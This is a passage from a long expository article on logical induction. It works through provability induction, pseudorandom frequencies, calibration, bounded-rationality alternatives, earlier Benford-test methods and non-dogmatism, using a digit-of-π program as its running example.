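The next step is to combine all efficient traders into one. A program can list them by pairing every computer program with every time limit that is a polynomial in n. Each pair defines a trader that runs the program within the limit and places the order it outputs, or no order if it outputs nothing valid. Every efficient trader appears on this list.

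Each trader gets a budget, because if the algorithm simply added up all the traders' orders, one trader's unlimited losses could offset another's unlimited gains. A subroutine scales down each trader's orders so that it cannot lose more than its budget of b dollars in any plausible world. The budget a successful trader will need is not known in advance, so the algorithm includes a copy of every trader with every whole-dollar budget. The copy of trader k with budget b joins on day k, and its orders count with weight 1/2^(k+b).

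With these weights, the combined trader can lose at most $2, the sum of each budget times its weight. If some efficient trader could exploit the agent, then one of its budgeted copies could too. The combined trader holds a fixed fraction of that copy's bets and loses at most $2 on all the others, so its gains would also be unlimited. But the agent sets its prices each day so that the combined trader never gains more than a dollar. So no efficient trader exploits the agent.

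Nothing in the algorithm is specific to arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues note that one could replace every basic sentence with a number, so that the deductive process revealed only facts like "92305 or 19666 is true". Knowledge of how sentences about prg are related comes from the traders, because the list of all efficient traders includes some that trade exactly those sentences.

### A trader who buys at 80 cents

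The result that applies to prg is called provability induction. It covers any efficiently computable sequence of theorems, meaning a list whose nth member a program can write down in time polynomial in n. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to the nth theorem on day n tends to 1 as n grows. If the sentences in the sequence are all refutable instead, the probability tends to 0.

The sentences "prg(1) is 0, 1 or 2", "prg(2) is 0, 1 or 2" and so on form such a sequence, since each is quick to write down and has a proof in PA.

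Suppose that on infinitely many days n, the price of "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" is 80 cents or less. A trader can buy a share on one of these days and hold it until the deductive process proves the sentence, at which point the share is worth a dollar in every plausible world. The trader then waits for the next such day and buys again.

The trader earns at least 20 cents per round and never holds more than one unsettled share. After k rounds, its net worth is at least 0.2k − 0.8 dollars in every plausible world, so it never falls below −80 cents and grows without limit. The trader therefore exploits the agent, which is impossible if the agent is a logical inductor. So the price can be 80 cents or less on only finitely many days. The same argument works for 99 cents, with a profit of one cent per round, and for any other price below a dollar, so the price must tend to a dollar.

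This trader breaks two of the rules, but both faults are easy to fix. It should buy gradually, using the slope from 80 to 90 cents, rather than abruptly, and it should hold at most one unsettled share in total. It then earns at least 10 cents on each share.

The trader also has to check whether a share has paid out, which could take more time than it has that day. It can run the check in the background, with n steps on day n, and treat the share as unsettled until the check finishes. The trader may wait longer than necessary to buy again, but every check finishes eventually, so it still makes unlimited gains if shares are cheap on infinitely many days.

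The list contains every efficient strategy, including the one that bets on prg outputting 3 every time, so nobody has to prove that the trader's strategy is sound. The agent's prices have to respond to the strategies that make money, and this one makes money because the sentences it bets on are theorems.

By the same reasoning, the agent can become nearly certain that each new output will be 0, 1 or 2 even when it knows that the universal claim is false. Suppose a different program outputs 3 on its first thousand inputs and only 0, 1 or 2 after that. The trader loses less than a dollar on each of the first thousand shares and profits on all the later ones, so the price of a share in the next output being 0, 1 or 2 still tends to 1.

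### Running ahead of the proofs

Garrabrant and colleagues say that an agent assigns the right probabilities in a timely manner if its error on the nth sentence on day n shrinks to zero as n grows. For the sentences about prg, this means that for any margin, such as 0.01, the probability it assigns to the nth sentence on day n eventually stays within that margin of 1.

Checking the nth sentence on day n is a convention. The sentences about even inputs also form an efficiently computable sequence, and so do those about odd inputs, so the agent eventually predicts two new outputs a day. It can also learn to predict the output for input n² on day n, or even for input 10^n, because that number takes only n + 1 digits to write.

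The deductive process may be much slower. Suppose it settles each output by running the program, and takes until day 1 for the first input, day 10 for the second, day 100 for the third and so on. By day 1,000,000 it has settled seven outputs, and it will not settle the millionth until day 10^999,999. Yet from some day onwards, the agent gives a probability close to 1 on day n that the nth output will fit. Its lead over deduction keeps growing, and would grow faster if the program slowed down faster.

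For the version of prg defined with the digits of π, once PA has proved that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, it can prove that prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2 without computing the digit, because this holds whatever the digit is. The agent's lead over the deductive process matters most when a program has no such shortcut, or when the deductive process confirms outputs only by running the program in full, which is the case Garrabrant and colleagues describe.

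A high price on day n would be less useful if it could collapse the next day and recover only when the proof arrived. A theorem called persistence of knowledge rules this out for large n. If the limiting probabilities of a sequence of sentences approach a sequence of values that a program can efficiently write down, then for large n the price of the nth sentence stays close to the nth value from day n onwards. For the sentences about prg, the limiting probabilities are all 1, so the largest amount by which the nth sentence's price falls below 1, from day n onwards, shrinks to zero as n grows. A trader can enforce this by writing out the first n sentences on day n and buying any whose price has fallen too far below 1.

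Garrabrant and colleagues compare the agent to G. H. Hardy, who received pages of results from Srinivasa Ramanujan, mostly without proofs. A program that generates theorems by heuristic methods corresponds to Ramanujan, and the deductive process corresponds to Hardy's slow checking. After Hardy has verified enough results, he begins to trust new ones that he is far from able to prove. The real Ramanujan made some mistakes about the primes. Provability induction still works if the source makes a finite number of mistakes, but not if it keeps making them.

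Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, argued in the discussion below Yuan's article that if mathematicians have a repeatable procedure for making creative leaps, an efficient trader can presumably follow it, so a logical inductor's prices must become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' predictions. Mike Shulman, a mathematician, doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians rely on could be written as efficient lists of precise statements, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. The sentences about prg avoid this difficulty because their pattern is easy to write down.

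*Math for AI safety* (2026) applies logical induction to programs that have to decide whether to cooperate with one another. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When it finds no proof within its time limit, it cannot represent that cooperation is still likely. A logical inductor would give such a program a probability that its opponent will cooperate while the search for a proof continued.

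### When the learning begins

Provability induction guarantees that the agent will eventually learn that each new output will fit, but not how soon. The logical induction criterion doesn't set a probability for day 100. Laplace's rule gives one after 100 successes, but it relies on assumptions about random sampling that the criterion doesn't need.

No general method could supply the missing dates. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a deadline after which the price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence were provable. We could then decide whether any sentence was provable by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and one for a margin and a day past its deadline on which the price was still more than that margin below 1. If the sentence had a proof, the first search would find it. If not, the second would succeed, because a logical inductor's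 limiting probability for an unprovable sentence is always below 1. But no program can decide in general which sentences PA proves, so no program can compute the deadlines.

The same obstacle applies to patterns, because a sequence can consist of one theorem repeated forever. A bound may still exist for prg in particular, but the criterion does not provide one.

The trader who buys at 80 cents may put very little pressure on the agent. Suppose again that the nth output takes until day 10^(n−1) to settle. If the trader buys its first share on day 2, it gets paid on day 10. It buys a second share that day and gets paid on day 1,000,000,000. It then buys a third, which pays out on day 10^999,999,999. By then the trader has earned 60 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their traders to make the proofs simple and that cleverer ones could profit sooner. But any trader with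 limited funds has to wait for some of its bets to pay out, and in this example payouts are rare.

Another theorem, closure under finite perturbations, shows that the criterion does not constrain the prices on any particular day. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a logical inductor remains one even if someone sets all its prices to 0 on the 23rd day. If a trader could exploit the altered prices, another could exploit the original ones by placing the same orders, with the zero prices for day 23 written into its formulas. The two traders' wealth would differ only by the result of one day's trading, which is limited.

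The same argument applies to any finite number of days. An agent could give probability 0 to "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" for the first trillion days and still satisfy the criterion. The criterion therefore does not determine what probabilities an agent should assign to the possible values of prg(4) on day 4. It describes how a good learning method behaves in the long run, and guidance for a particular day has to come from a particular algorithm.

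### The cost of running the algorithm

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct is far too slow to be useful in practice. It searches for prices by trying one list of fractions after another. With only ten sentences, priced to the nearest hundredth, there are 101^10 possible lists, or about 10^20, and the algorithm has to check each list it tries against up to 1,024 combinations of true and false. The number of sentences grows as more traders join, and the prices have to become more precise every day.

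The order in which traders join causes further delay. If the list runs through programs from shortest to longest, a trader that needs 100 bits of code is roughly number 2^100 on the list and joins on about day 10^30. Someone interested in prg could move a suitable trader to the front and still satisfy the criterion. But this requires knowing in advance which pattern to look for, and a general method of learning is supposed to make that unnecessary.

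Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which weighs every computable hypothesis and which no computer can carry out exactly. The algorithm's basic method of rewarding accurate experts and penalising complicated ones is nevertheless common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that the algorithm cannot concentrate on a question that matters for a decision. An agent that urgently needed to know about prg(4) could not direct the algorithm to work on it.

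The agent can do less computation by restricting the traders, for example to those that need at most about n² steps. It then only has to set prices that simpler strategies can't exploit, so it learns fewer patterns. The 2016 paper leaves open how much faster the prices would converge if the agent spent more time on them each day.

### Bounded and alternative versions

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that learns from bets using much less computation. In each round, the agent chooses one of several options and estimates the reward it will receive. It draws on a collection of hypotheses, each of which specifies an option to choose and the reward to expect from it.

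They set two conditions for a rational agent. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it. The agent can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward predicted in those tests exceeds the total received by an amount that grows without limit.

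Suppose in round n the agent can take either 80 cents or a ticket worth a dollar if prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2. One hypothesis always recommends the ticket and predicts a reward of a dollar. This prediction is always correct, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. After the last rejection, the agent always estimates its own reward at a dollar. To avoid overestimating on average, it has to take the ticket in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

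Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. The hypothesis with the highest bid determines what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that keep bidding more than the reward run out of money, and no hypothesis can bid more than it has. Small regular allowances let them bid again.

This agent takes only slightly longer to run than its hypotheses. If each hypothesis needs at most about n² steps in round n, the agent can run in n² steps multiplied by any easily computed function that grows to infinity, however slowly. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, some extra factor is necessary.

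Oesterheld and colleagues' agent needs less computation partly because its task is easier. It sees its reward after each choice, so prg(n) must be run before the next round, whereas a logical inductor can learn even when the answers arrive with ever-longer delays. The new guarantees hold only in the limit, and Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell us in practice what odds to accept on something like Goldbach's conjecture. They leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions would make an agent's beliefs about related sentences fit together, as a logical inductor's prices do.

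Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) propose a different kind of market in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*. They object that logical induction assumes a set of axioms without explaining why anyone should trust them, and that it doesn't use the logical form that connects a general claim to its instances.

In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's market, anyone who holds a share in the universal claim about prg must let an opponent exchange it for a share in any finite set of instances. The new share pays a dollar only if all of those instances are true, so an opponent who has found a bad output can make the share worthless by including that instance. The traders are again efficient programs, but payouts depend on the results of running prg on particular inputs, so no proof from PA is needed. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call the framework very theoretical but think an ordinary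 auction could put it into practice.

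## Patterns that hold only some of the time

A logical inductor's probability for "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" tends to 1, but this doesn't determine how the inductor should divide its belief among the three values. Provability induction doesn't determine it either, because it covers only lists made up entirely of theorems or entirely of refutable sentences, and "prg(n) = 2" is true for some inputs and false for others.

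To set a probability from frequencies, an agent first has to find the right group of inputs. If three outputs in ten are 2, and the agent knows nothing unusual about input n, it should give "prg(n) = 2" a probability of about 0.3. But every input belongs to many groups. The number 57 is odd, is a multiple of 3 and leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 20, and outputs of 2 may be more common in one of these groups than in another.

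### Unpredictable to a particular agent

The digits of π are fixed, so they can look random only to a reasoner with limited time. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define randomness relative to the reasoner, using weightings. A weighting gives each sentence in a list a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers must sum to infinity. If every weight is 0 or 1, the weighting picks out a subsequence, such as the sentences about even inputs. Weights in between include a sentence partially.

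A weighting is available only if an efficient program can write down a formula for the nth weight by day n, under the same rules that apply to traders. The formula can use the agent's own prices up to that day, so a weighting can count mainly the sentences the agent prices above 50 cents.

Take a list of sentences that PA can settle, and let t_i be 1 if the ith sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The list is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every available weighting w,

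(w_1·t_1 + … + w_n·t_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n) → p as n grows.

The condition is that no method available to the agent can find a subsequence where the sentences are true more often or less often than p. If tosses of a biased coin decided which sentences were true, the list would meet this condition with probability 1.

The theorem on learning pseudorandom frequencies applies to any efficiently computable sequence of sentences that is pseudorandom with frequency p. It shows that the probability assigned to the nth sentence on day n tends to p.

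The proof again uses a trader that buys cheap shares one at a time. Suppose the frequency is 0.3, but the price is below 25 cents on infinitely many days. The trader buys on those days. Its purchases form one of the available weightings, so in the long run three in ten of its shares pay a dollar and the rest pay nothing, for an average profit of at least 5 cents a share. Early losses can put the trader in debt, but only by a limited amount, because the fraction of winning shares approaches 0.3. The trader therefore exploits the agent. If the price is too high infinitely often, a trader can sell shares instead.

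Provability induction is the special case in which the frequency is 1.

### Splitting belief among 0, 1 and 2

Let d be the digit of π in position Ack(n,n), as in the definition of prg. To apply the theorem to prg, we need to assume that for each digit k from 0 to 9, the sentences stating that d = k are pseudorandom with frequency 1/10. Garrabrant and colleagues assume much the same when they conclude that a logical inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to d being 7.

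This is stronger than assuming that the ten digits are equally common in π. The positions Ack(n,n) are so far apart that changing the digits at all of them would not affect the overall frequencies. The first three digits are easy to compute, but a finite number of exceptions makes no difference.

When helper(n) is not 17, four of the ten digits lead to an output of 0, three to 1 and three to 2. When it is 17, two lead to 0, two to 1 and six to 2. The table shows the probabilities an agent should reach, and those of an agent that ignores the helper and uses overall frequencies.

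| Output | helper(n) is not 17 | helper(n) = 17 | Helper ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.295 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.315 |

The last column is a weighted average of the other two. Since helper(n) is n mod 20, it equals 17 for one input in twenty, and the overall frequency of 2 is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.315.

A trader can exploit the agent that ignores the helper. On days 17, 37, 57 and so on, the trader buys a share in "prg(n) = 2" for 31.5 cents. Six in ten of these shares pay a dollar, so the average profit is 28.5 cents a share. On the same days, the trader can also sell shares in "prg(n) = 0" for 39 cents, for an average profit of 19 cents a share. As before, waiting for old bets to settle only delays the trader's gains.

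The basic theorem doesn't cover the full list of sentences "prg(n) = 2", because a weighting that counts only inputs 17, 37, 57 and so on gives a frequency of 0.6 instead of 0.3. Garrabrant and colleagues have a more general theorem, on varied pseudorandom frequencies, in which the target probability p_n can change from sentence to sentence. The target can depend on the agent's prices, but an efficient procedure must be able to compute it by day n. If the weighted average of p_n − t_n tends to 0 for the available weightings, then the gap between the nth price and p_n also tends to 0.

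For "prg(n) = 2", let p_n be 0.6 when n mod 20 is 17 and 0.3 otherwise. Any available weighting splits into a part on inputs where the helper is 17 and a part on the rest. By the assumption about π, the average of p_n − t_n tends to 0 on each part that has infinite total weight. A part with finite total weight has a vanishing effect on the overall average as the total weight grows. The condition therefore holds, and the agent's price for "prg(n) = 2" approaches 0.6 on days when the helper is 17 and 0.3 on other days. The same argument gives the other prices in the first two columns.

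### When the helper is slow too

Suppose instead that the helper is as hard to compute as prg. For example, let helper(n) be the remainder when the two-digit number formed by the two digits of π just after position Ack(n,n) is divided by 20. Each of the 20 possible remainders comes from five of the hundred possible pairs; 17, for instance, comes from 17, 37, 57, 77 and 97. The agent now cannot tell on day n whether helper(n) is 17. If all the three-digit blocks starting at these positions are equally common and unpredictable, the prices in the last column of the table become the correct ones.

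The agent could still know how the two programs are related. It could give "prg(n) = 2" a probability of 0.6 if helper(n) is 17, without knowing whether helper(n) is 17. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a correlation of this kind, with 2 more likely when the helper outputs 17, but give no numbers. The figures below come from applying their theorem on pseudorandom affine sequences to this version of prg.

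An affine sequence is a list of portfolios, each a fixed amount of cash plus shares bought and sold. The nth portfolio here combines buying one share of "prg(n) = 2 and helper(n) = 17" with selling 0.6 shares of "helper(n) = 17". It is worth 40 cents if helper(n) is 17 and prg(n) is 2, and −60 cents if helper(n) is 17 and prg(n) is something else. It is worth nothing if helper(n) is not 17.

The theorem assumes that PA determines the value of every portfolio and that the portfolios' sizes are bounded. If the portfolios' average value also tends to 0 under every available weighting, the price of the nth portfolio on day n tends to 0.

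The derivation needs two assumptions, both of which follow from the one about three-digit blocks:

- Among cases where the helper is 17, no available method can find a subsequence in which the frequency of 2 differs from 0.6. The average value of a portfolio in these cases is then 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0 cents.
- The sentences "helper(n) = 17" are pseudorandom with frequency 1/20.

The first assumption implies that the price of "prg(n) = 2 and helper(n) = 17" approaches 0.6 times the price of "helper(n) = 17". The second implies that the price of "helper(n) = 17" approaches 0.05, so the price of the combined sentence approaches 0.03. The conditional probability is the price of the combined sentence divided by the price of "helper(n) = 17", so it approaches 0.03/0.05 = 0.6.

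Without the second assumption, the two prices could both shrink to 0, and their ratio could then be anything. Even at 0.05, the division magnifies errors. If the agent priced the combined sentence at 0.035 instead of 0.03, the conditional probability would be 0.7 instead of 0.6. The result also concerns only the agent's prices on day n. It doesn't establish whether the agent's price for "prg(n) = 2" would move to 0.6 once it had computed helper(n).

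### Calibration and bias

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for logical inductors. Suppose that, for infinitely many n, the inductor gives the nth sentence a probability between 0.55 and 0.65 on day n. If the frequency of truth among those sentences converges, its limit is in that range.

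Calibration is a weak test. The agent that ignores the helper is perfectly calibrated, because it gives "prg(n) = 2" a probability of 0.315 every day and 31.5% of these sentences are true. A forecaster whose 80% predictions come true too rarely can also cheat by giving 80% to some sentences known to be true.

A stricter test measures bias, the average difference between price and truth, under every available weighting. If only inputs where the helper is 17 are counted, the agent that ignores the helper prices "prg(n) = 2" too low by 0.285 on average. Under any available weighting, a logical inductor's bias either converges to 0 or keeps returning close to 0 without converging.

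An example from Garrabrant and colleagues shows that the second possibility matters. It uses a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a cluster are all true if a certain digit of π is even and all false if it is odd. That digit is in position Ack(1,1) for the first cluster, Ack(2,2) for the second, and so on.

The first three digits are 1, 6 and 5, so the sentences in the second cluster are true and those in the first and third are false. After 11 sentences, 91% have been true, but after 111 only 9% have. The fourth cluster will bring the figure back to 91% or down to less than 1%. An agent that cannot predict the digits should give every sentence in a new cluster a probability of 0.5. It will look badly calibrated almost all the time, except briefly when the frequency of truth crosses 50%, because each cluster makes up about nine tenths of the list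 by its end.

Checking the agent's probability for each sentence conditional on the truth values of all the earlier ones might not correct for this. The first n − 1 sentences have 2^(n−1) possible combinations of truth values, and small errors in that many conditional probabilities could add up to a useless answer.

### Gamblers and patience

Clusters also make it hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) replace the digits with tosses of a fair coin. A forecaster predicts the first toss once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on. It sees each toss only after making all its predictions about that toss.

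The best forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.5 every time. If the penalty is the square of the error, this forecaster loses 0.25 points per prediction, or about 278 points over the first 1,111 predictions. A gambler who always gives heads a probability of 1 loses at most 111 points over the same period if the fourth toss is heads. If that toss is tails, a gambler who always bets on tails does as well. After every large cluster, one of these two gamblers is far ahead of the best forecaster, and a learning method that follows whichever predictor has the best record so far will follow that gambler rather than the forecaster.

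Giving later predictions less weight would solve this case but would fail if the clusters grew fast enough. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor instead compare forecasters only on predictions spaced far enough apart that each result arrives before the next prediction. The gambler then gets one bet per toss and loses about half of them. Their algorithm eventually matches any forecaster in its pool that makes the best possible predictions. This can take an extremely long time, and they had no guarantee for a pool whose best forecaster is good but not optimal.

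*Logical Induction* uses the same idea. A weighting is patient if the total weight it puts on the days between n and some later day f(n) never exceeds a fixed limit. The function f can grow very fast, which leaves time for old sentences to be settled. The theorem on varied pseudorandom frequencies requires the condition to hold only for patient weightings. A patient weighting cannot put almost all its weight on the latest cluster, so the clusters count as pseudorandom with frequency 1/2, provided the agent cannot predict whether the digits are even. A logical inductor's prices for the sentences in these clusters therefore tend to 0.5, even though its record looks bad.

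Spacing also gives a stronger guarantee about bias. If an efficient program can find out whether each sentence in a subsequence is true before the agent has to assign a probability to the next, the agent's average bias on that subsequence converges to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues call this unbiasedness from feedback. In the cluster example, the chosen sentences would have to be extremely far apart, but about half of them would turn out to be true, as the agent's probabilities implied.

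The trader in the proof bets a small fixed fraction of its wealth on each sentence, so a string of losses shrinks its bets without bankrupting it. If the agent kept underpricing these sentences on average, the trader's wealth would grow without limit.

### Patterns the agent misses

A pattern that takes too long to detect has no effect on the agent's probabilities on day n. Suppose computing helper(n) takes about 2^n steps and its values look random until then. On day n the agent gives "prg(n) = 2" a probability of about 0.315, whatever helper(n) will turn out to be. By day 2^n, however, an efficient trader has had time to compute it. We can apply the theorem on varied frequencies to a list that has the sentence about prg(n) in place 2^n and "1 + 1 = 2" in every other place. If the digit of π is still unpredictable on that day, the probability of "prg(n) = 2" must be close to 0.6 or 0.3,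 depending on the helper. If the helper took as long to compute as the Ackermann function, the agent would in practice never learn the pattern.

The agent may also miss a pattern that covers only finitely many inputs, because its guarantees concern only the long run.

Some lists have no stable frequency to learn, even on widely spaced subsequences. The agent must still respect any logical relations between the sentences, and its bias must keep returning close to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that, beyond these constraints, its probabilities may be "pure guesswork".

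These theorems assume pseudorandomness, which no amount of testing can confirm because it is a claim about every method available to the agent, including methods that use the agent's own probabilities. The probability of 0.6 for prg therefore depends on the assumption that the digits of π are pseudorandom. If some efficient method could predict the digits, the agent would learn to use it, and 0.6 would be the wrong probability.

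### Earlier attempts

Researchers had looked for this kind of learning before the logical induction criterion existed. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) bases its test on Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many collections of numbers. Under this law, a fraction log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30103) of the numbers begin with a 1. Powers of 3 provably follow it.

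The Benford test uses a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. The first is 27, the second is 3^27 (about 7.6 trillion), and the third is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion 3s. Probably nobody will ever know the third number's first digit. A program passes the test if its probability for "the nth number begins with a 1" tends to log₁₀ 2. The test relies on the assumption that the numbers in this sequence follow Benford's law and that their first digits contain no pattern a fast program could use.

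Anyone can pass the test by writing 0.30103 into the program, so the general version requires a program to find the right frequency for every list that fast programs cannot split into parts with different frequencies. To allow for chance variation, the frequency in the first m cases selected by a program K bits long may deviate by up to a constant times K·√(log log m)/√m, which is enough to accommodate real coin tosses.

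*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) describes a failed method based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, with a time limit added so that a computer can run it. The algorithm draws programs at random, favouring short ones, until it finds one that correctly answers every question settled so far. It then uses that program's answer to the next question as its guess. Because the programs can make random choices, one might expect those that say "yes" to the Benford sentences 30% of the time to do best.

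Keeping a program only if all its answers are right causes trouble, because it favors programs whose answers depend on each other. Let A and B be the claims that two different huge numbers begin with a 1. Suppose the algorithm must assign a probability to "A is true if and only if B is true" before it can compute either. If both numbers follow Benford's law independently, the right probability is 0.30² + 0.70², or about 0.58. Later, after it has had time to compute that B is true, the algorithm must assign a probability to A.

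A program that earlier answered "yes" to the combined claim should now answer "yes" to A. If its earlier answer was wrong, it will be eliminated anyway, so being consistent can't reduce its chance of surviving. As a result, the surviving programs answer "yes" to A about 58% of the time when B is true and about 42% of the time when B is false. The right figure is 30% in both cases, because B has no bearing on A.

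A commenter on the post found a gap in Garrabrant's original example, so Garrabrant replaced it with one in which the algorithm faces only these two kinds of question. He acknowledged that he had no formal proof of the failure, but suspected that it would affect any method that scores whole programs by how many answers they get right and then samples them by score and simplicity.

The algorithm that passed the general test, in the 2016 Benford paper, searches directly for the right group. Given a sentence, it looks for a short program that describes a group containing that sentence, then for other short programs that pick out a part of the group with a noticeably different frequency of truth. For "prg(57) = 2", it might first try the group of all sentences "prg(n) = 2". Once enough outputs are known to show that the frequency differs for inputs with a remainder of 17, the algorithm has to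 move to that narrower group, where the frequency is 0.6. The evidence against a bad group grows roughly with the square root of the number of settled cases, so it eventually outweighs the penalty for a longer description.

This algorithm is not designed to obey the laws of probability, even in the limit. It could learn a good frequency for each value of prg separately without using the fact that the program has only one output. Another method, inductive coherence, could learn logical relations of that sort but not frequencies. The two solutions seemed hard to reconcile, according to *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work took place.

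Logical induction achieves both, largely because a trader does not have to answer every question. A trader that uses only Benford's law can bet on A and ignore the combined claim, and its profits depend only on the bets it makes. The agent can also revise its earlier answers, which the programs in the failed attempt could not do. When it learns that B is true, it can lower its price for "A if and only if B" from 0.58 to 0.30 without changing its price for A.

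## The probability of the universal claim itself

Because PA neither proves nor refutes the universal claim about prg, a bet on it is never settled. A logical inductor must still assign the claim a probability every day, and these probabilities must converge.

If the price of a claim kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy one share below 40 cents and sell it above 60. It would earn at least 20 cents a round, even if nobody ever proved or disproved the claim. The trader must hold only one share at a time. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a trader who bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 could profit on every completed round and still face unlimited losses in some plausible worlds. A trader with the one-share limit would exploit the agent if the price kept swinging, so the price of every sentence must converge.

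Similar traders force the limiting probabilities to be coherent over PA. The sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" therefore has limiting probability 1 for every n, and so does any finite conjunction of these sentences, such as "the first million outputs are all 0, 1 or 2".

Coherence does not determine the probability of the universal claim, but a theorem about logical inductors, called non-dogmatism, constrains it. The limiting probability is below 1 for every sentence the axioms do not prove and above 0 for every sentence they do not refute. The axioms neither prove nor refute the universal claim about prg, so its limiting probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

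### A trader who bets on a bad output

If the probability of the universal claim tended to 1, the probability of its negation, "prg outputs something other than 0, 1 or 2 on some input", would tend to 0.

A trader starts with a dollar. It buys one share of the negation when the price is below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, a third below 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than its dollar, but if the price tended to 0, the number of shares it held would grow without bound.

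PA does not refute the negation, so on every day at least one plausible world makes it true. In that world k shares are worth k dollars. The trader's net worth never falls below −$1 in any plausible world and has no upper limit, so it exploits the agent. The price of the negation therefore can't tend to 0. A trader who buys the universal claim in the same way shows that its price can't tend to 0 either. (As before, the full proof makes each purchase gradual.)

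If the negation's price instead fell steadily to 10 cents and stayed there, the trader would buy three shares and stop. It could gain at most $3, which the criterion permits.

The strategy also fails against a single instance. A trader might collect shares in "prg(4) is not 0, 1 or 2" as they get cheaper, but the shares become worthless in every plausible world once the deductive process proves that the output is 0, 1 or 2.

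If the universal claim is true, the trader who bets against it is never paid and loses up to a dollar. Its unlimited winnings exist only in worlds that PA cannot rule out, and one could reasonably ask why an agent should care about them. An agent that gave every universal claim probability 1 until it found a counterexample would be right about prg. The Gaifman condition would require the same answer here, but the condition conflicts with other requirements on the agent.

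Bayes's theorem can never move a probability away from 0 or 1, which is a reason for caution in assigning either value. Under Cromwell's rule, only logical truths and falsehoods should have those probabilities. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". A logical inductor can break the rule on any particular day, because the logical induction criterion does not constrain single days, but it cannot break the rule in the limit.

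### How close to certainty the agent can get

Non-dogmatism gives no figure for how far the probability must stay from 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a more precise version, the Occam bounds, which depends on how complicated the sentence is. Let κ be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence on some fixed universal computer. The programs must be written so that none is the beginning of another. Then there is a positive constant C, the same for all sentences, such that the limiting probability is

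- at least C·2^(−κ) if PA does not refute the sentence;
- at most 1 − C·2^(−κ) if PA does not prove it.

Each additional bit in the shortest program halves the guaranteed distance from certainty.

The proof gives each sentence a budget of 2^(−κ) dollars. These budgets total at most one dollar because no program is the beginning of another. For a whole number k, a trader buys up to k + 1 shares of any sentence whose price is below its budget divided by k + 1. If the price of a sentence that PA does not refute settles below half that threshold, the trader eventually holds all k + 1 shares and has gained at least k dollars in some plausible world. If no constant C worked, this would happen for every k, and a weighted combination of these traders would exploit the agent.

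No program can compute κ in general, but the trader can run more and more programs and use the shortest one found so far that prints the sentence. Until it finds the shortest such program, it underestimates the budget, which only makes it buy less.

The bounds are almost useless as an estimate for prg. If the shortest program that prints the universal claim has 2,000 bits, the agent's limiting probability is at most 1 − C/2^2,000, where 2^2,000 is about 10^602. Even if C were 1, the bound would allow a probability of 0.999…9, with about 600 nines. C also depends on the particular logical inductor and could be very small.

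### Where the doubt goes

Suppose a logical inductor's limiting probability for the universal claim is 0.9. The remaining 0.1 is spread over completions of PA in which the claim is false. A completion settles every sentence PA leaves open by consistently adding either the sentence or its negation.

In the completions that together have probability 0.1, prg outputs 3 on a nonstandard input, but every ordinary instance still holds, so no observed output can count against these completions. Garrabrant and colleagues say the agent doubts the universal claim because its deductive process never provides evidence against nonstandard numbers.

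PA proves that the universal claim is equivalent to PA's own consistency, so this agent also gives "PA is consistent" a limiting probability of 0.9. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, found that doubt about PA's consistency can affect what an agent expects of itself. He adds an instruction to the usual algorithm that sets all prices to 0 forever if PA turns out to be inconsistent. The instruction never runs, but it allows PA to prove that every price has a limit.

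PA proves that the agent's probability for "1 = 1" tends to 1 if PA is consistent and to 0 if it is not. If the agent's probability that PA is consistent tends to 0.9, then its expectation of this limit also tends to 0.9, even though its actual probability for "1 = 1" tends to 1. Garrabrant asked whether some logical inductor over PA avoids this mismatch. A commenter proposed one but then found an error in the proof.

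### Claims about all inputs up to a bound

The agent becomes confident about enormous finite ranges even while it doubts the claim about all inputs. Let f be any computable function, and consider the sentences "prg(x) is 0, 1 or 2 for every x up to f(n)" for n = 1, 2, 3, .... If f(n) is Ack(n,n), the fourth sentence covers more inputs than anyone could check. The sentences are short because they refer to f(n) without writing out its value, and PA proves each of them by going through finitely many cases. Provability induction therefore applies, and the probability the agent assigns to the nth sentence on day n tends to 1.

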